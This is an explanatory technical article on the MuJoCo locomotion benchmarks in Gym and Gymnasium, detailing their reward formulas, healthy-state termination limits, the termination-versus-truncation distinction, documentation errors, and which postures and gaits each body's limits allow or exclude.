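# Healthy-state termination limits in MuJoCo locomotion tasks and the gaits they exclude

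## The simulated bodies, their rewards and how an episode ends

Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are six simulated robots that researchers use to test reinforcement-learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts its behaviour toward the actions that brought more reward. In all six tasks the reward grows with forward speed.

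In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, an episode ends early if the body leaves set limits on torso height and, depending on the task, torso angle or other values. This usually means the body has fallen. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such limits, so every episode runs until time is up.

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is the physics engine for all six. A user describes a jointed body in an XML text file, and MuJoCo calculates how the body moves and what forces arise when it touches the ground. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, Roboti LLC first developed the engine, and DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022.

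Gym is a Python library from OpenAI that gives learning algorithms and simulated tasks a common interface, so a researcher can run one algorithm on many tasks without rewriting it. The Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe it as having clearer rules than Gym about how an attempt ends.

The MuJoCo tasks have been part of this software since 2016 and are now at version 5, usually written as a suffix, as in Hopper-v5. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used them, though the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic by the standards of actual robots. Scores from versions 4 and 5 are not always comparable. HalfCheetah behaves identically in both, but the foundation changed several of the other tasks in ways that affect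 training. The numbers below are the version 5 defaults.

### The six bodies

Three of the bodies are planar, so they can move forward and back, rise and drop, and tip forward or backward, but cannot fall sideways. The simplest is the one-legged Hopper. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* lists four parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and three motors, one at each joint. The torso starts 1.25 m above the ground.

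Walker2d is a Hopper with a second leg, and its torso also starts at 1.25 m. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes seven body parts and six motors. In versions 2 to 4, the right foot had a friction of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9.

HalfCheetah is a planar runner with one back leg and one front leg. It has nine parts and eight joints, six of them motorised. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives no starting torso height in metres. The height coordinate starts near zero, so it must measure displacement from the starting pose rather than height above the floor. As a rough guide to scale, a related cheetah model hosted on Hugging Face has its centre at a height of 0.7 m.

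Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions and can topple in any direction. Ant has a torso, four two-segment legs and eight motors. Its torso starts at a height of 0.75 m, and it weighs about 911 g in total, according to Farama Foundation's *Ant*. Humanoid has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 motors, the most of the six bodies. Its torso starts at 1.4 m. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* limits each motor command to 0.4 in either direction, while the other five bodies allow 1.

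Swimmer is a chain of three links with two motors. It moves through what Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* calls a two-dimensional pool by pushing against fluid friction. It has no legs and no torso height.

### Steps, returns and critics

In each step, the learner receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the positions and velocities of the body's parts (11 numbers for Hopper, 348 for Humanoid). It then chooses an action, which sets a torque for every motor. MuJoCo applies those torques for a short stretch of simulated time, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. By default, the observation leaves out how far forward the body has travelled.

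An episode runs from a slightly randomized starting pose until the environment needs a reset, and by default lasts at most 1,000 steps. The duration of a step differs between tasks, so a full episode covers 8 seconds of simulated time in Hopper and Walker2d, 15 in Humanoid, 40 in Swimmer, and 50 in Ant and HalfCheetah.

The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, in current practice usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns a higher return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most algorithms count later rewards for less:

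return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. The default is 0.99 in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a version of the Hopper task from another software library. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away, which is less than a second in Hopper, counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. A body that earned exactly 1 on every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The discount factor therefore determines how much future reward a learner can lose when an episode stops.

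The return that will follow from a given state is unknown during training, so many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts the return still to come, either from a state, as in Proximal Policy Optimization, or from a particular action in that state, as in Soft Actor-Critic. If the critic predicts a high return after one action and a low return after another, the algorithm pushes the policy toward the first action without having to run both to the end of the episode.

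### The reward formula

All six tasks share one basic formula:

reward = forward weight × forward velocity + healthy reward − control weight × (sum of the squared motor commands)

Forward velocity is the distance the body moved during the step divided by the step's duration, and it is negative if the body moved backward. The healthy reward is a constant added for each step on which the body stays within its limits; HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no healthy reward. The control cost penalizes large torques. Ant and Humanoid also have a contact cost, which penalizes strong forces between the body and its surroundings.

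| Task | Forward weight | Healthy reward per step | Control-cost weight | Contact-cost weight | Simulated time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 s |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.05 s |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.015 s |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | 0.05 s |
| Swimmer | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none | 0.04 s |

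A Hopper that stands still collects about 1 per step, the same as the forward reward for moving at 1 m/s. Humanoid's healthy reward of 5 equals the forward reward for running at 4 m/s, so a learner can score well by staying upright and hardly moving. Gymnasium lists 3,800 as Hopper's reward threshold, the usual mark of a solved task. A Hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps gets 1,000 of that from the healthy reward and needs an average speed of about 2.8 m/s to get the rest.

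The control cost varies much more than the table suggests, because the bodies differ in how many motors they have and how hard those motors can push. With every motor at its limit, the cost per step is a negligible 0.003 for Hopper, about 0.27 for Humanoid, 0.6 for HalfCheetah and 4 for Ant. Ant's cost is then four times its healthy reward, so an Ant that thrashes at full torque without getting anywhere loses about 3 points per step even while it counts as healthy. A HalfCheetah that does nothing earns zero, and one that uses its motors without moving forward earns less than zero. Ant's contact cost is small by comparison, below 0.04 per step, because version 5 clips the forces before squaring them.

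Two version changes affect older scores. Before version 5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid received the healthy reward on every step, even one that left the body unhealthy. The Farama Foundation treated this as a bug and reports that the fix makes learning faster. The contact cost also differs between versions. In version 4, a bug held it at zero for Humanoid, and Ant left it out unless the user switched it on.

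The reward formula has no terms for the angle of the torso or which parts of the body touch the ground, and no penalty for falling over. Posture enters only through the healthy-state limits. A body outside them loses the healthy reward and, by default, the episode ends.

### Termination and truncation

An episode can end in two ways, and the difference matters for everything that a learner concludes about falling.

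An episode terminates when the body reaches a state that ends the attempt under the task's rules, after which no further reward is available. For example, a Hopper episode terminates when the torso drops below its minimum height. Towers and colleagues note that theorists usually model termination as entry into an absorbing state, an imagined state that the learner never leaves and that always gives zero reward.

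Truncation ends an episode at a set limit of 1,000 steps, even though the episode could have continued. The observation does not include the time remaining, so the policy cannot change its behavior as the limit approaches. HalfCheetah and Swimmer never terminate, so every episode in those tasks ends by truncation.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the race, the driver should cross it as fast as possible, even if a crash would follow, because nothing after the line counts. If the race is truncated there instead, the driver should take the last corner as though another lap were coming. Similarly, when an episode is truncated at step 1,000 while the Hopper is in mid-leap, the critic should still count the rewards from the hops that would have followed. When the Hopper falls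 at step 300, the episode terminates, and the correct value for everything afterwards is zero.

For years the software made it easy to confuse the two endings. In Gym before version 0.26, each step returned a single true-or-false flag, "done", which became true for both a fall and a time limit. A separate field recorded whether the time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know about it. Gym's old *Half Cheetah* page says that the episode "terminates" when it exceeds 1,000 steps, although by the present definitions a HalfCheetah never terminates. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation looked at the top four Google results for DQN tutorials and found that only one handled the two endings correctly. The others treated running out of time as a failure, which makes the critic's training targets wrong.

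Gym 0.26 replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The designers considered modifying the flag to also carry the reason an episode ended, but rejected this because old programs would have kept running and silently ignored the reason. They preferred a change that forced people to fix their code.

The new flags leave task designers some freedom to decide which endings count as termination and which as truncation. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. But MuJoCo can keep simulating a fallen Hopper indefinitely, and it will continue past the fall if a user sets `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false. A fallen body might crawl or get up again. Under the default setting it cannot earn reward for either, because the task's designers chose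 to end the episode at the fall.

The decision to end an episode is separate from the reward formula and affects learning only through the rewards it cuts off. From the formula alone, a researcher would expect the best policy to be the one that moves fastest for the least torque, upright or not. How much does the stopping rule change that, and which gaits does it exclude?

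## The healthy check and its limits in each task

The healthy check runs after MuJoCo simulates each step and returns true or false. It tests whether the torso's height is within a fixed range and, in some tasks, does the same for the torso's angle or the rest of the state. It doesn't test for contact with the floor, so a Humanoid with one hand on the ground is healthy as long as its torso is high enough.

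### One step in code order

The blogger bailiping (2020), in *Mujoco*, reproduced the source code of version 3 of Gym's Hopper. One step of that code runs in this order:

1. The code stores the torso's horizontal position.
2. MuJoCo simulates four substeps of 0.002 s each, with the same motor commands throughout. The number of substeps is the frame skip.
3. The code reads the new horizontal position and divides the distance covered by 0.008 s to get the forward velocity.
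4. It computes the control cost, the forward reward and the healthy reward. The healthy reward depends on the healthy check, which therefore runs here, on the state after the last substep.
5. It builds the observation, adds up the reward, runs the check again to set the flag that ends the episode, and returns all of these to the learner.

The second run of the check always gives the same result as the first, because nothing has moved in between. The simulation runs first, so the reward and the termination flag are both based on the state that the action led to.

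The check does not cover the substeps in between, so a torso that dipped below the limit and came back up within one step would pass. Hopper and Walker2d run the check 125 times per simulated second, Humanoid about 67 times and Ant only 20 times. Even for Ant, little can happen between checks, since a body that starts falling from rest drops about 1.2 cm in 0.05 s. The frame skip is adjustable in version 5, though, and raising it increases the time between checks.

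For Hopper the check itself comes to a few lines:

```
is_healthy(state):
    z     = torso height
    angle = torso angle
    rest  = all positions and velocities
            except horizontal position and height

    height_ok = 0.7 < z < infinity
    angle_ok  = -0.2 < angle < 0.2
    state_ok  = -100 < v < 100 for every v in rest

    return height_ok and angle_ok and state_ok
```

The body is unhealthy if it fails any one test, even for a single step. A torso at 0.699 m counts the same as a torso flat on the floor. The check ignores earlier steps, so it treats a falling body the same as one getting back up. The other three tasks use the same structure with fewer tests.

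### The limits

The Farama Foundation documents the default limits of version 5 separately for each task. The table converts the angles to degrees and gives each height as a share of the torso's starting height.

| Task | Torso height | Share of starting height | Torso angle | Other state values | Test for finite values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | above 0.7 m, no upper limit | above 56% | within ±0.2 rad (±11.5°) | within ±100 | covered by the ±100 range |
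| Walker2d | 0.8 to 2.0 m | 64% to 160% | within ±1 rad (±57.3°) | no limit | none listed |
| Ant | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 27% to 133% | no limit | no limit | yes |
| Humanoid | 1.0 to 2.0 m | 71% to 143% | no limit | no limit | none listed |

The healthy check uses the height of the torso's reference point, near its middle, rather than that of its lowest part. In the Hopper model file that bailiping reproduces, the torso is an upright capsule whose axis runs from 1.05 m to 1.45 m above the floor, with the reference point at 1.25 m. The torso can sink 0.55 m from there before the episode ends. Walker2d allows a drop of 0.45 m, Ant 0.55 m and Humanoid 0.4 m.

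Walker2d may lean 57.3° in either direction, five times as far as Hopper, which may lean 11.5°. The size of the bodies doesn't explain the gap, because in those model files their torsos, thighs and lower legs have the same dimensions, and both bodies start at the same height. One plausible reason is that Hopper has no second foot to catch itself with, so a modest lean already means a fall, but the Foundation gives no reason for either number.

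Ant and Humanoid have no angle test, so their healthy check uses torso height as a proxy for torso orientation.

The default observation includes most of the values that the healthy check uses. Torso height comes first in all four tasks, and torso angle comes second in Hopper and Walker2d. A policy can therefore learn roughly where the limits lie from the states in which its episodes ended, although it is not given the limits.

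### What Hopper's ±100 range adds

Hopper is the only task with a range for the rest of its state. The range covers the torso angle, the three joint angles and six velocities, but not horizontal position or height.

The four angles can hardly ever trigger this check. The torso angle has its own limit of 0.2. The thigh and leg joints bend through at most 150° (2.6 radians), and the foot through 45° either way, so a joint angle near 100 radians would mean the simulation had broken down. The check therefore mainly limits the velocities. It fails when the torso moves at 100 m/s or some part rotates at 100 radians per second, about 16 turns per second. At that rate a thigh would cross its entire range of motion in 0.026 s, or a little over three steps.

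Hopper's healthy state range catches cases where a leg joint rotates implausibly fast or the simulated values no longer make physical sense, even though the torso is upright and high enough to pass the angle and height tests. Ordinary hopping stays far from this limit.

The test has to use the raw velocities because Hopper's observation clips every velocity to between −10 and 10, and a test on the clipped values could never fail. The learner therefore cannot tell from the observation whether a joint is turning at 15 radians per second or at 95, though a joint at the higher speed is close to ending the episode.

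The ±100 range also rejects the infinite and "not a number" (NaN) values that an unstable simulation can produce. An infinite value lies outside the range, and range comparisons with NaN are always false in standard floating-point arithmetic, so both fail the check. Ant instead requires every state value to be finite, according to the Farama Foundation. The current documentation lists neither test for Walker2d and Humanoid. A non-finite torso height would still fail their height test for the same reasons, but a non-finite value in one joint could pass until it spread to the torso. That should not take long, because forces pass between linked parts.

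MushroomRL's port of Hopper differs in applying the ±100 range to every position and velocity, including horizontal position, so its Hopper becomes unhealthy after travelling 100 m. This has no effect in an ordinary episode of 8 simulated seconds, because the Hopper would have to average 12.5 m/s to travel that far. In a one-minute episode, however, a Hopper running steadily at 3 m/s would reach the limit after about 33 seconds, and the episode would end as though it had fallen.

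### Switching termination off

By default, a failed check ends the episode. If `terminate_when_unhealthy` is set to false, episodes in all four tasks run to the time limit, as they always do in HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

One reason for the default is to avoid wasting samples. Farama Foundation's *Load custom quadruped robot environments*, a tutorial on putting other robots into the Ant task, gives the purpose of termination as avoiding "useless" time steps. If an untrained Hopper falls after 50 steps, a million steps of training with termination on contain 20,000 attempts at hopping. With termination off, they contain 1,000 attempts, each followed by 950 steps in which the Hopper is mostly on the floor.

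### When the environment pays the healthy reward

Versions of the software differ on whether the constant reward for healthy steps is also given on the last step of an episode, when the body has just become unhealthy.

In the older Walker2d source that bailiping reproduces, the step function adds an "alive bonus" of 1 on every call, before it checks whether the walker has fallen. Version 3 introduced a condition under which the Hopper receives the healthy reward if the body is healthy *or* `terminate_when_unhealthy` is true. That setting is true by default, so the Hopper still receives 1 for the step on which it falls. The condition has an effect only when termination is off, and then the Hopper receives the reward only for healthy steps. MushroomRL's Hopper has the same rule.

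Version 5 drops the second half of the condition and gives the healthy reward only on healthy steps, whether or not termination is on. The Farama Foundation had already documented the reward this way for version 4, but according to its version 5 changelog, earlier versions gave it on every step. That is accurate for the default setting, but with termination off, version 3's Hopper already gave it only on healthy steps.

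A port can also give the healthy reward less often than Gymnasium does. In MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the environment gives it only if the body is healthy *and* termination is on. With termination off, that Ant never receives a healthy reward, even while it stands upright. The table shows the reward given per step in each case when the healthy reward is set to 1.

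| Situation | Hopper, version 3 | Hopper, version 5 | MushroomRL's Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination on, body healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Termination on, final unhealthy step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination off, body healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Termination off, body unhealthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one example, a Hopper's torso sinks from 0.705 m to 0.695 m in a single step while the Hopper moves forward 0.016 m, which is a velocity of 2 m/s. All three motors run at half strength, so the control cost is 0.00075. Version 3 returns a reward of about 3 and version 5 a reward of about 2, and both end the episode. Both versions count the forward reward in full and subtract no penalty for the fall.

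One healthy reward per episode makes little difference to a trained Hopper that scores in the thousands, but it matters more early in training, when episodes are short. A Humanoid that falls on its 20th step collects 100 points of healthy reward under the old rule and 95 under the new one. The old rule also gave the step that led to a fall the same healthy reward as a step that kept the body up. That probably explains why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix, though its announcement gives no figure for the gain.

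These rules also affect experiments that remove termination. Setting the flag to false in version 5 changes when the episode ends but not the reward formula. In MushroomRL's Ant, the same edit also removes the healthy reward, so either change could cause a difference in the learned gait.

### Where the numbers came from

The simulated bodies are older than the healthy-state limits. Hopper comes from work by Erez, Tassa and Todorov on model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the body to plan its next movements instead of learning them by trial and error. The Farama Foundation notes that Humanoid comes from work by the same three people on optimizing trajectories.

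The limits originated in reinforcement learning research. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues trained a Hopper with their new algorithm, trust region policy optimization, and ended an episode when the torso's height or angle crossed a threshold. Ant derives from another 2015 paper, on generalized advantage estimation, by Schulman, Moritz, Levine, Jordan and Abbeel, who ended an episode when their biped dropped below 0.8 m or their quadruped below 0.2 m. In 2016, the rllab library gathered tasks of this kind into a benchmark, and Gym released its own set.

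Ant's floor of 0.2 m is the same as the quadruped's in 2015, but the biped's floor rose from 0.8 m to 1.0 m in Gym's Humanoid. For a torso that starts at 1.4 m, this cuts the room for crouching by a third, from 0.6 m to 0.4 m. Farama's version history for Humanoid does not mention the change. All of these limits are round numbers, which suggests that people chose them by eye to match what a fall looks like.

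In version 2 and earlier, the limits were constants in the step function, so researchers had to edit the source to change them. Version 3 made them arguments that users can set when creating the task. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, versions 2 and 3 moved from Gymnasium to a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics, in June 2025, so reproducing an old result under the old reward rule may require installing that package.

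### Errors in the published limits

Several published descriptions of the limits are wrong, and some are backwards. According to the rllab benchmark paper, a Hopper episode ends when |θ| < 0.2, where θ is the torso angle. That rule would end the episode when the torso is upright and let it continue when it has tipped over.

The Farama Foundation's old Gym page for Hopper inverts two limits in the same way. According to the page, an episode ends when the torso's height exceeds 0.7 m, because the "hopper has hopped too high", or when the absolute angle is less than 0.2 radians, because the Hopper has fallen down. A Hopper starts at 1.25 m with an angle within 0.005 radians of zero, so every episode would end on its first step under those rules. The code never worked this way. The old Gym page for Walker2d has the limits the right way round.

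Anyone who rebuilt Hopper from the inverted description would notice the error within seconds. A less obvious error appears in one edition of the Farama Foundation's Walker2d documentation, which swaps the two observation indices for the torso angle, so that the index given for the default setting points to the right thigh joint. Following it would end the episode whenever the right thigh bent past 57°, although the joint allows 150°. The walker would still run and learn, but with an unusually stiff leg. That edition also lists a test for finite values, which the current one omits.

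The remaining documentation errors are harmless. The version 4 documentation for Hopper describes the ranges as closed, so a torso at exactly 0.7 m would pass, while the version 3 code and the version 5 documentation exclude the endpoints. A simulated torso will almost never land on exactly 0.7 m. The Humanoid page gives the substep duration as 0.001 s but then multiplies by 0.003 s, and only the second value produces the stated step of 0.015 s.

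### Limits for other bodies

Since version 5, users can load other robots into these tasks, and the default limits rarely suit them. The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 gives three examples. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, runs in the Ant task with a height range of 0.48 to 0.68 m instead of the default 0.2 to 1.0 m. The smaller quadruped Go1 uses 0.195 to 0.75 m. OP3, a small humanoid, runs in the Humanoid task with a range of 0.275 to 0.5 m. The default range for that task starts at 1.0 m, so with the defaults every OP3 episode would end on its first step.

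A range that is too loose is harder to notice. With Ant's default minimum height of 0.2 m, ANYmal could sink from 0.48 m almost to that limit and still collect the healthy reward, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

The height is also measured from the zero level of the scene, not from the surface under the robot. The Foundation's quadruped tutorial says the range should run from minus infinity to infinity in scenes with different levels of elevation. Otherwise, a Go1 climbing a staircase would pass 0.75 m while walking normally, and the episode would end. But an infinite range removes the height test, and since Ant has no angle test, only a non-finite state value could then end the episode early.

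## Which postures and gaits the limits rule out and which they let through

Whether a posture passes the healthy check depends on leg length, how far the joints bend, and the thickness of the body part resting on the floor. The model files list these measurements, so the torso's height in a given posture can be calculated by adding up lengths.

The table covers the postures that matter most. The lengths for Hopper and Walker2d come from the model files that bailiping's post reproduces. Those for Humanoid come from the same post's file for HumanoidStandup, a related task in which a humanoid starts lying on its back, and may differ from those of Gym's standing Humanoid by several centimetres. All the heights are calculated, not simulated, and assume that body and floor are rigid. MuJoCo lets bodies sink slightly into the floor, so a simulated torso would sit a little lower.

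| Body and posture | Torso height | Minimum height | Healthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing straight | 1.21 m | 0.7 m | yes |
| Hopper, kneeling upright | 0.70 m | 0.7 m | no, on the boundary |
| Walker2d, standing straight | 1.21 m | 0.8 m | yes |
| Walker2d, kneeling upright | 0.70 m | 0.8 m | no |
| Ant, torso resting on the floor, any way up | 0.25 m | 0.2 m | yes |
| Humanoid, standing straight | 1.20 m | 1.0 m | yes |
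| Humanoid, legs straight, bent 60° at the hips | 1.02 m | 1.0 m | yes |
| Humanoid, legs straight, bent 90° at the hips | 0.83 m | 1.0 m | no |
| Humanoid, kneeling upright | 0.83 m | 1.0 m | no |
| Humanoid, one hand on the floor | at most 0.84 m | 1.0 m | no |

### Hopper

Hopper has the tightest limits of the four bodies, and its angle limit excludes the most gaits. At the maximum lean of 11.5°, the top of the 0.4 m torso is only 8 cm ahead of the bottom. The limit therefore rules out running at a steep tilt, and also somersaults, because the torso has to pass through every angle. Crawling violates both the angle and height limits.

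The angle limit also ends the episode in an ordinary fall. If the Hopper topples stiffly, pivoting at the ankle, its torso has sunk only 2 cm when it reaches the 11.5° limit and is still about half a metre above the height limit.

The height limit matters only if the leg folds while the torso stays upright. The lowest such posture of interest is a kneel, with the knee joint 0.05 m above the floor (the thickness of the thigh). The thigh adds 0.45 m and the middle of the torso is another 0.20 m up, for a total of exactly 0.70 m. The rule requires more than 0.7 m, and any lean lowers the torso further, so no posture with the knee on the floor passes. The kneeling height may well match the limit by coincidence.

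A Hopper with its foot flat on the floor can't get near that height. Its ankle bends 45° either way, which keeps the lower leg within 45° of vertical. The hip and knee bend only backwards, so the thigh can't tilt back further than the lower leg. With the foot flat, the torso can't go below about 0.93 m, and even there the body would be toppling forward, because the foot is too short to support it.

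Hopper has no maximum height, so the height limit allows hops of any height. The angle limit still constrains high hops, because the push-off must not make the torso turn too fast. A hop that lasts 0.3 seconds, for example, rises about 11 cm. If the torso is vertical at take-off and turns at 40° per second, it will be outside the angle limit when the foot lands, unless the Hopper swings its leg to counter the rotation.

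Hopping backwards, shuffling along on the foot and standing still all pass as well. They earn less, but only because of the reward formula.

### Walker2d

Walker2d has the same torso, thigh and lower leg as Hopper, so its kneeling height is also 0.70 m. This is 10 cm below its minimum height of 0.8 m. A lunge with one knee on the floor and the other foot planted fails for the same reason.

A Walker2d that topples stiffly reaches the height limit before the angle limit, the reverse of Hopper. Its torso drops below 0.8 m at a tilt of about 50°, short of the 57.3° angle limit. The angle limit matters mainly when the torso leans back while the legs still hold the hips up. Walker2d's hip joints bend only backwards, by up to 150°, so a thigh can't swing forward of the torso's line. With both legs straight beneath the hips and the torso at its maximum backward lean, the torso is at about 1.12 m,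 more than 30 cm above the height limit. When the torso leans forward, the legs must tilt at least as far from vertical as it does. At 57.3°, that puts the torso below 0.8 m unless the walker is high on its toes, with its torso most of a metre ahead of them. A Walker2d can therefore stay healthy while leaning far back, but it can hold a steep forward lean only for a moment, at push-off or in the air.

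Walker2d's wide angle range may also help it swing its thigh forward, a use the documentation doesn't mention. A person walking upright lifts the thigh forward with every step, but a Walker2d can bring its thigh ahead of vertical only by leaning its torso back. Hopper's limit would give it 11.5° of forward swing, while its own limit gives it up to 57.3°. This is an inference from the geometry, and the second foot remains the simpler explanation for the wider range.

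A flip is impossible under the default settings, because the torso angle leaves the healthy range partway round and the episode ends. With termination switched off, a Walker2d that flips and lands upright still counts as unhealthy. The torso rotates on a hinge joint with no limits, and MuJoCo stores its angle as a running total that doesn't return to zero after a full turn. After one flip the angle is about 6.28 radians, or −6.28 in the other direction, which is far outside the healthy range of −1 to 1. The walker gets no healthy reward for the rest of the episode unless it flips back.

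Hopper's torso hinge angle isn't wrapped either, so it stays outside the healthy range after a full flip. If a researcher removes termination to see whether a planar body will learn acrobatics, the body also loses 1 point of reward on every step after its first successful flip. Wrapping the angle to the range from −π to π before the health check would fix this.

Walker2d's health check doesn't cover the legs or feet, so a walker that hops on one leg and trails the other can pass as easily as one that takes alternate steps.

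### Ant

Ant's minimum height of 0.2 m rules out almost no postures, because the torso's centre can't normally get that low. The torso is a sphere with a radius of 0.25 m, and the healthy check measures the height of its centre, which is 0.25 m when the sphere rests on the floor. To fall below the limit, the torso would have to press 5 cm into the floor, which shouldn't happen in ordinary contact for a body that weighs less than a kilogram.

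Ant has no angle limit, and its spherical torso rests at the same height whichever way up it is, so an Ant lying on its back with its legs in the air counts as healthy. If it keeps its motors off, it collects the full healthy reward of 1 on every step until truncation, as much as an Ant that stands still on its feet.

That leaves the maximum height of 1.0 m as the only limit that matters in practice, apart from the test for finite values. The torso starts at 0.75 m, and an upward speed of 2.2 m/s from there would carry it past 1.0 m. An Ant episode that ends early has therefore almost certainly ended in a leap, not a fall. The limit penalizes bounding gaits that leave the ground by a quarter of a metre or more, but it allows rolling along the floor.

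Several research groups have added their own test for overturned Ants, which suggests that the problem comes up in practice. *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020) used Gym's version 3 Ant with the motors cut to a quarter of their strength. If the Ant flipped over, it received a penalty of 300 and the episode ended. The paper also replaced the usual reward with one based on distance from the centre of the arena, in which a step earned about 1 plus the number of goals completed, so the penalty was very large by comparison.

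*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) replaced the termination rule of the same version, with the stated purpose of letting the Ant recover from a fall. Its episodes ended only after the Ant had been upside down (torso tilted more than 2.7 radians, or 155°, from its normal position) for one second. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) marked an Ant in a maze as dead as soon as its torso dropped below 0.2 m or tilted past 90°. According to its appendix, an Ant that flips over cannot recover, so the rest of the episode is useless.

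These two positions are hard to reconcile. A one-second grace period makes sense only if some overturned Ants get back up, yet a 100° tilt ends the episode under one rule while the other lets it continue. Differences in motor strength or in how far the Ant has tipped could explain part of the disagreement. In either case the default check would have let the episode continue. If the maze Ant has the standard torso, the 0.2 m test in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* is as ineffective at detecting flips as Gymnasium's, and the 90° test catches all of them.

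Another fix is to raise the minimum height. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), which ran its Ant in a different simulator, ended episodes below 0.27 m. That is 2 cm above the resting height of the standard torso, so the episode ends if the Ant is lying on the floor, whichever way up it is. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) used the same minimum with a maximum of 1.3 m, which is 30 cm higher than Gymnasium's and leaves more room for jumping. Some of its policies learned from camera images, and its episodes also had to end when the robot left the frame, which may explain the maximum.

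Unlike the angle tests, the higher minimum ends the episode of an upright Ant that has briefly touched its belly to the ground, although the Ant could stand up again. Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning, describes its own rule only as ending the episode when the Ant "falls headfirst", which is imprecise because the Ant's torso is a ball.

### Humanoid

Humanoid's check tests only the torso's height, but this is enough to rule out deep squats. With the legs straight, the torso's reference point (in the middle of the chest) is at about 1.2 m, so the humanoid can crouch by much less than the 0.4 m between the starting height and the limit. A half squat passes, but a squat with the thighs horizontal fails because it leaves the chest at 0.8 m at most.

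Kneeling puts the Humanoid's chest 17 cm below the 1.0 m minimum, and crawling or a handstand puts it lower still. The check doesn't test for hand contact with the floor, but the middle of the chest is only 0.84 m from the tip of an outstretched hand, so any posture with a hand on the floor has the chest below 1.0 m. The chest is also below 1.0 m when the knees, hips or head touch the floor. In practice, a Humanoid that is touching the floor has to be standing on its feet to stay healthy.

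With its legs straight, a Humanoid can bend forward at the hips by roughly 60° before its chest drops below the 1.0 m limit. It can lean sideways or backwards as far as its balance allows, and turn to face any direction. The limits would also allow an airborne somersault if the chest stayed above 1.0 m throughout.

Researchers have seen several odd gaits within these limits. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained the Humanoid by randomly changing the policy's weights, running an episode with each changed version, and moving the weights toward the versions that scored best. The Humanoid learned a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. The team reported that such gaits never appeared with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm from the 2015 Hopper experiments.

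The healthy check can't explain that difference, because it permitted sideways walking under both TRPO and evolution strategies. Salimans and colleagues attribute it to exploration. TRPO randomly varies individual actions, which mostly produces a shakier version of the current gait. Evolution strategies vary the policy's weights, which changes the policy for a whole episode and can produce a different gait. The limits therefore permit many more gaits than any one algorithm will find.

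Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found more such gaits with an even simpler method. Their policies computed each motor command as a weighted sum of the observed values, without a neural network, and random search adjusted the weights. They ran the method on each task with 100 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). In some Humanoid runs the body hopped on one leg, and in others it walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits came from the seeds on which training was slower.

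All of these gaits keep the chest well above 1.0 m, and the reward formula does not penalize them either. The forward reward depends on how far the body moves along one axis, regardless of which way it faces, so a Humanoid that moves along it back-first earns the same as one that runs normally, if it is as fast and uses as little torque. "Walks backwards" could also mean travelling in the wrong direction, but that is unlikely here because Mania and colleagues removed the healthy reward during training. A body moving the wrong way would have had a negative score, and the search would have steered away from it.

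The limits also allow standing still, which is why Mania and colleagues removed the healthy reward. With the reward in place, their search found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. A Humanoid that does this scores 5,000 points, less a small control cost. Mania and colleagues point out that other researchers had counted the task as learned at scores of 2,500 and 5,280. A Humanoid can score 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. To score 5,280, it has to stay up and move forward at about 0.22 m/s, a slow shuffle, if the control cost is ignored. Mania and colleagues chose a threshold of 6,000, which requires about 0.8 m/s.

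*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reported similar trouble with a humanoid that learned to cross obstacle courses. The humanoid tended to exploit gaps in the task's specification or settle into a poor solution, producing "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". The paper reports that its results were sensitive to the termination condition, as well as to the algorithm, exploration strategy, reward and initial weights. This is good evidence that the termination condition matters for humanoids, though the paper doesn't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

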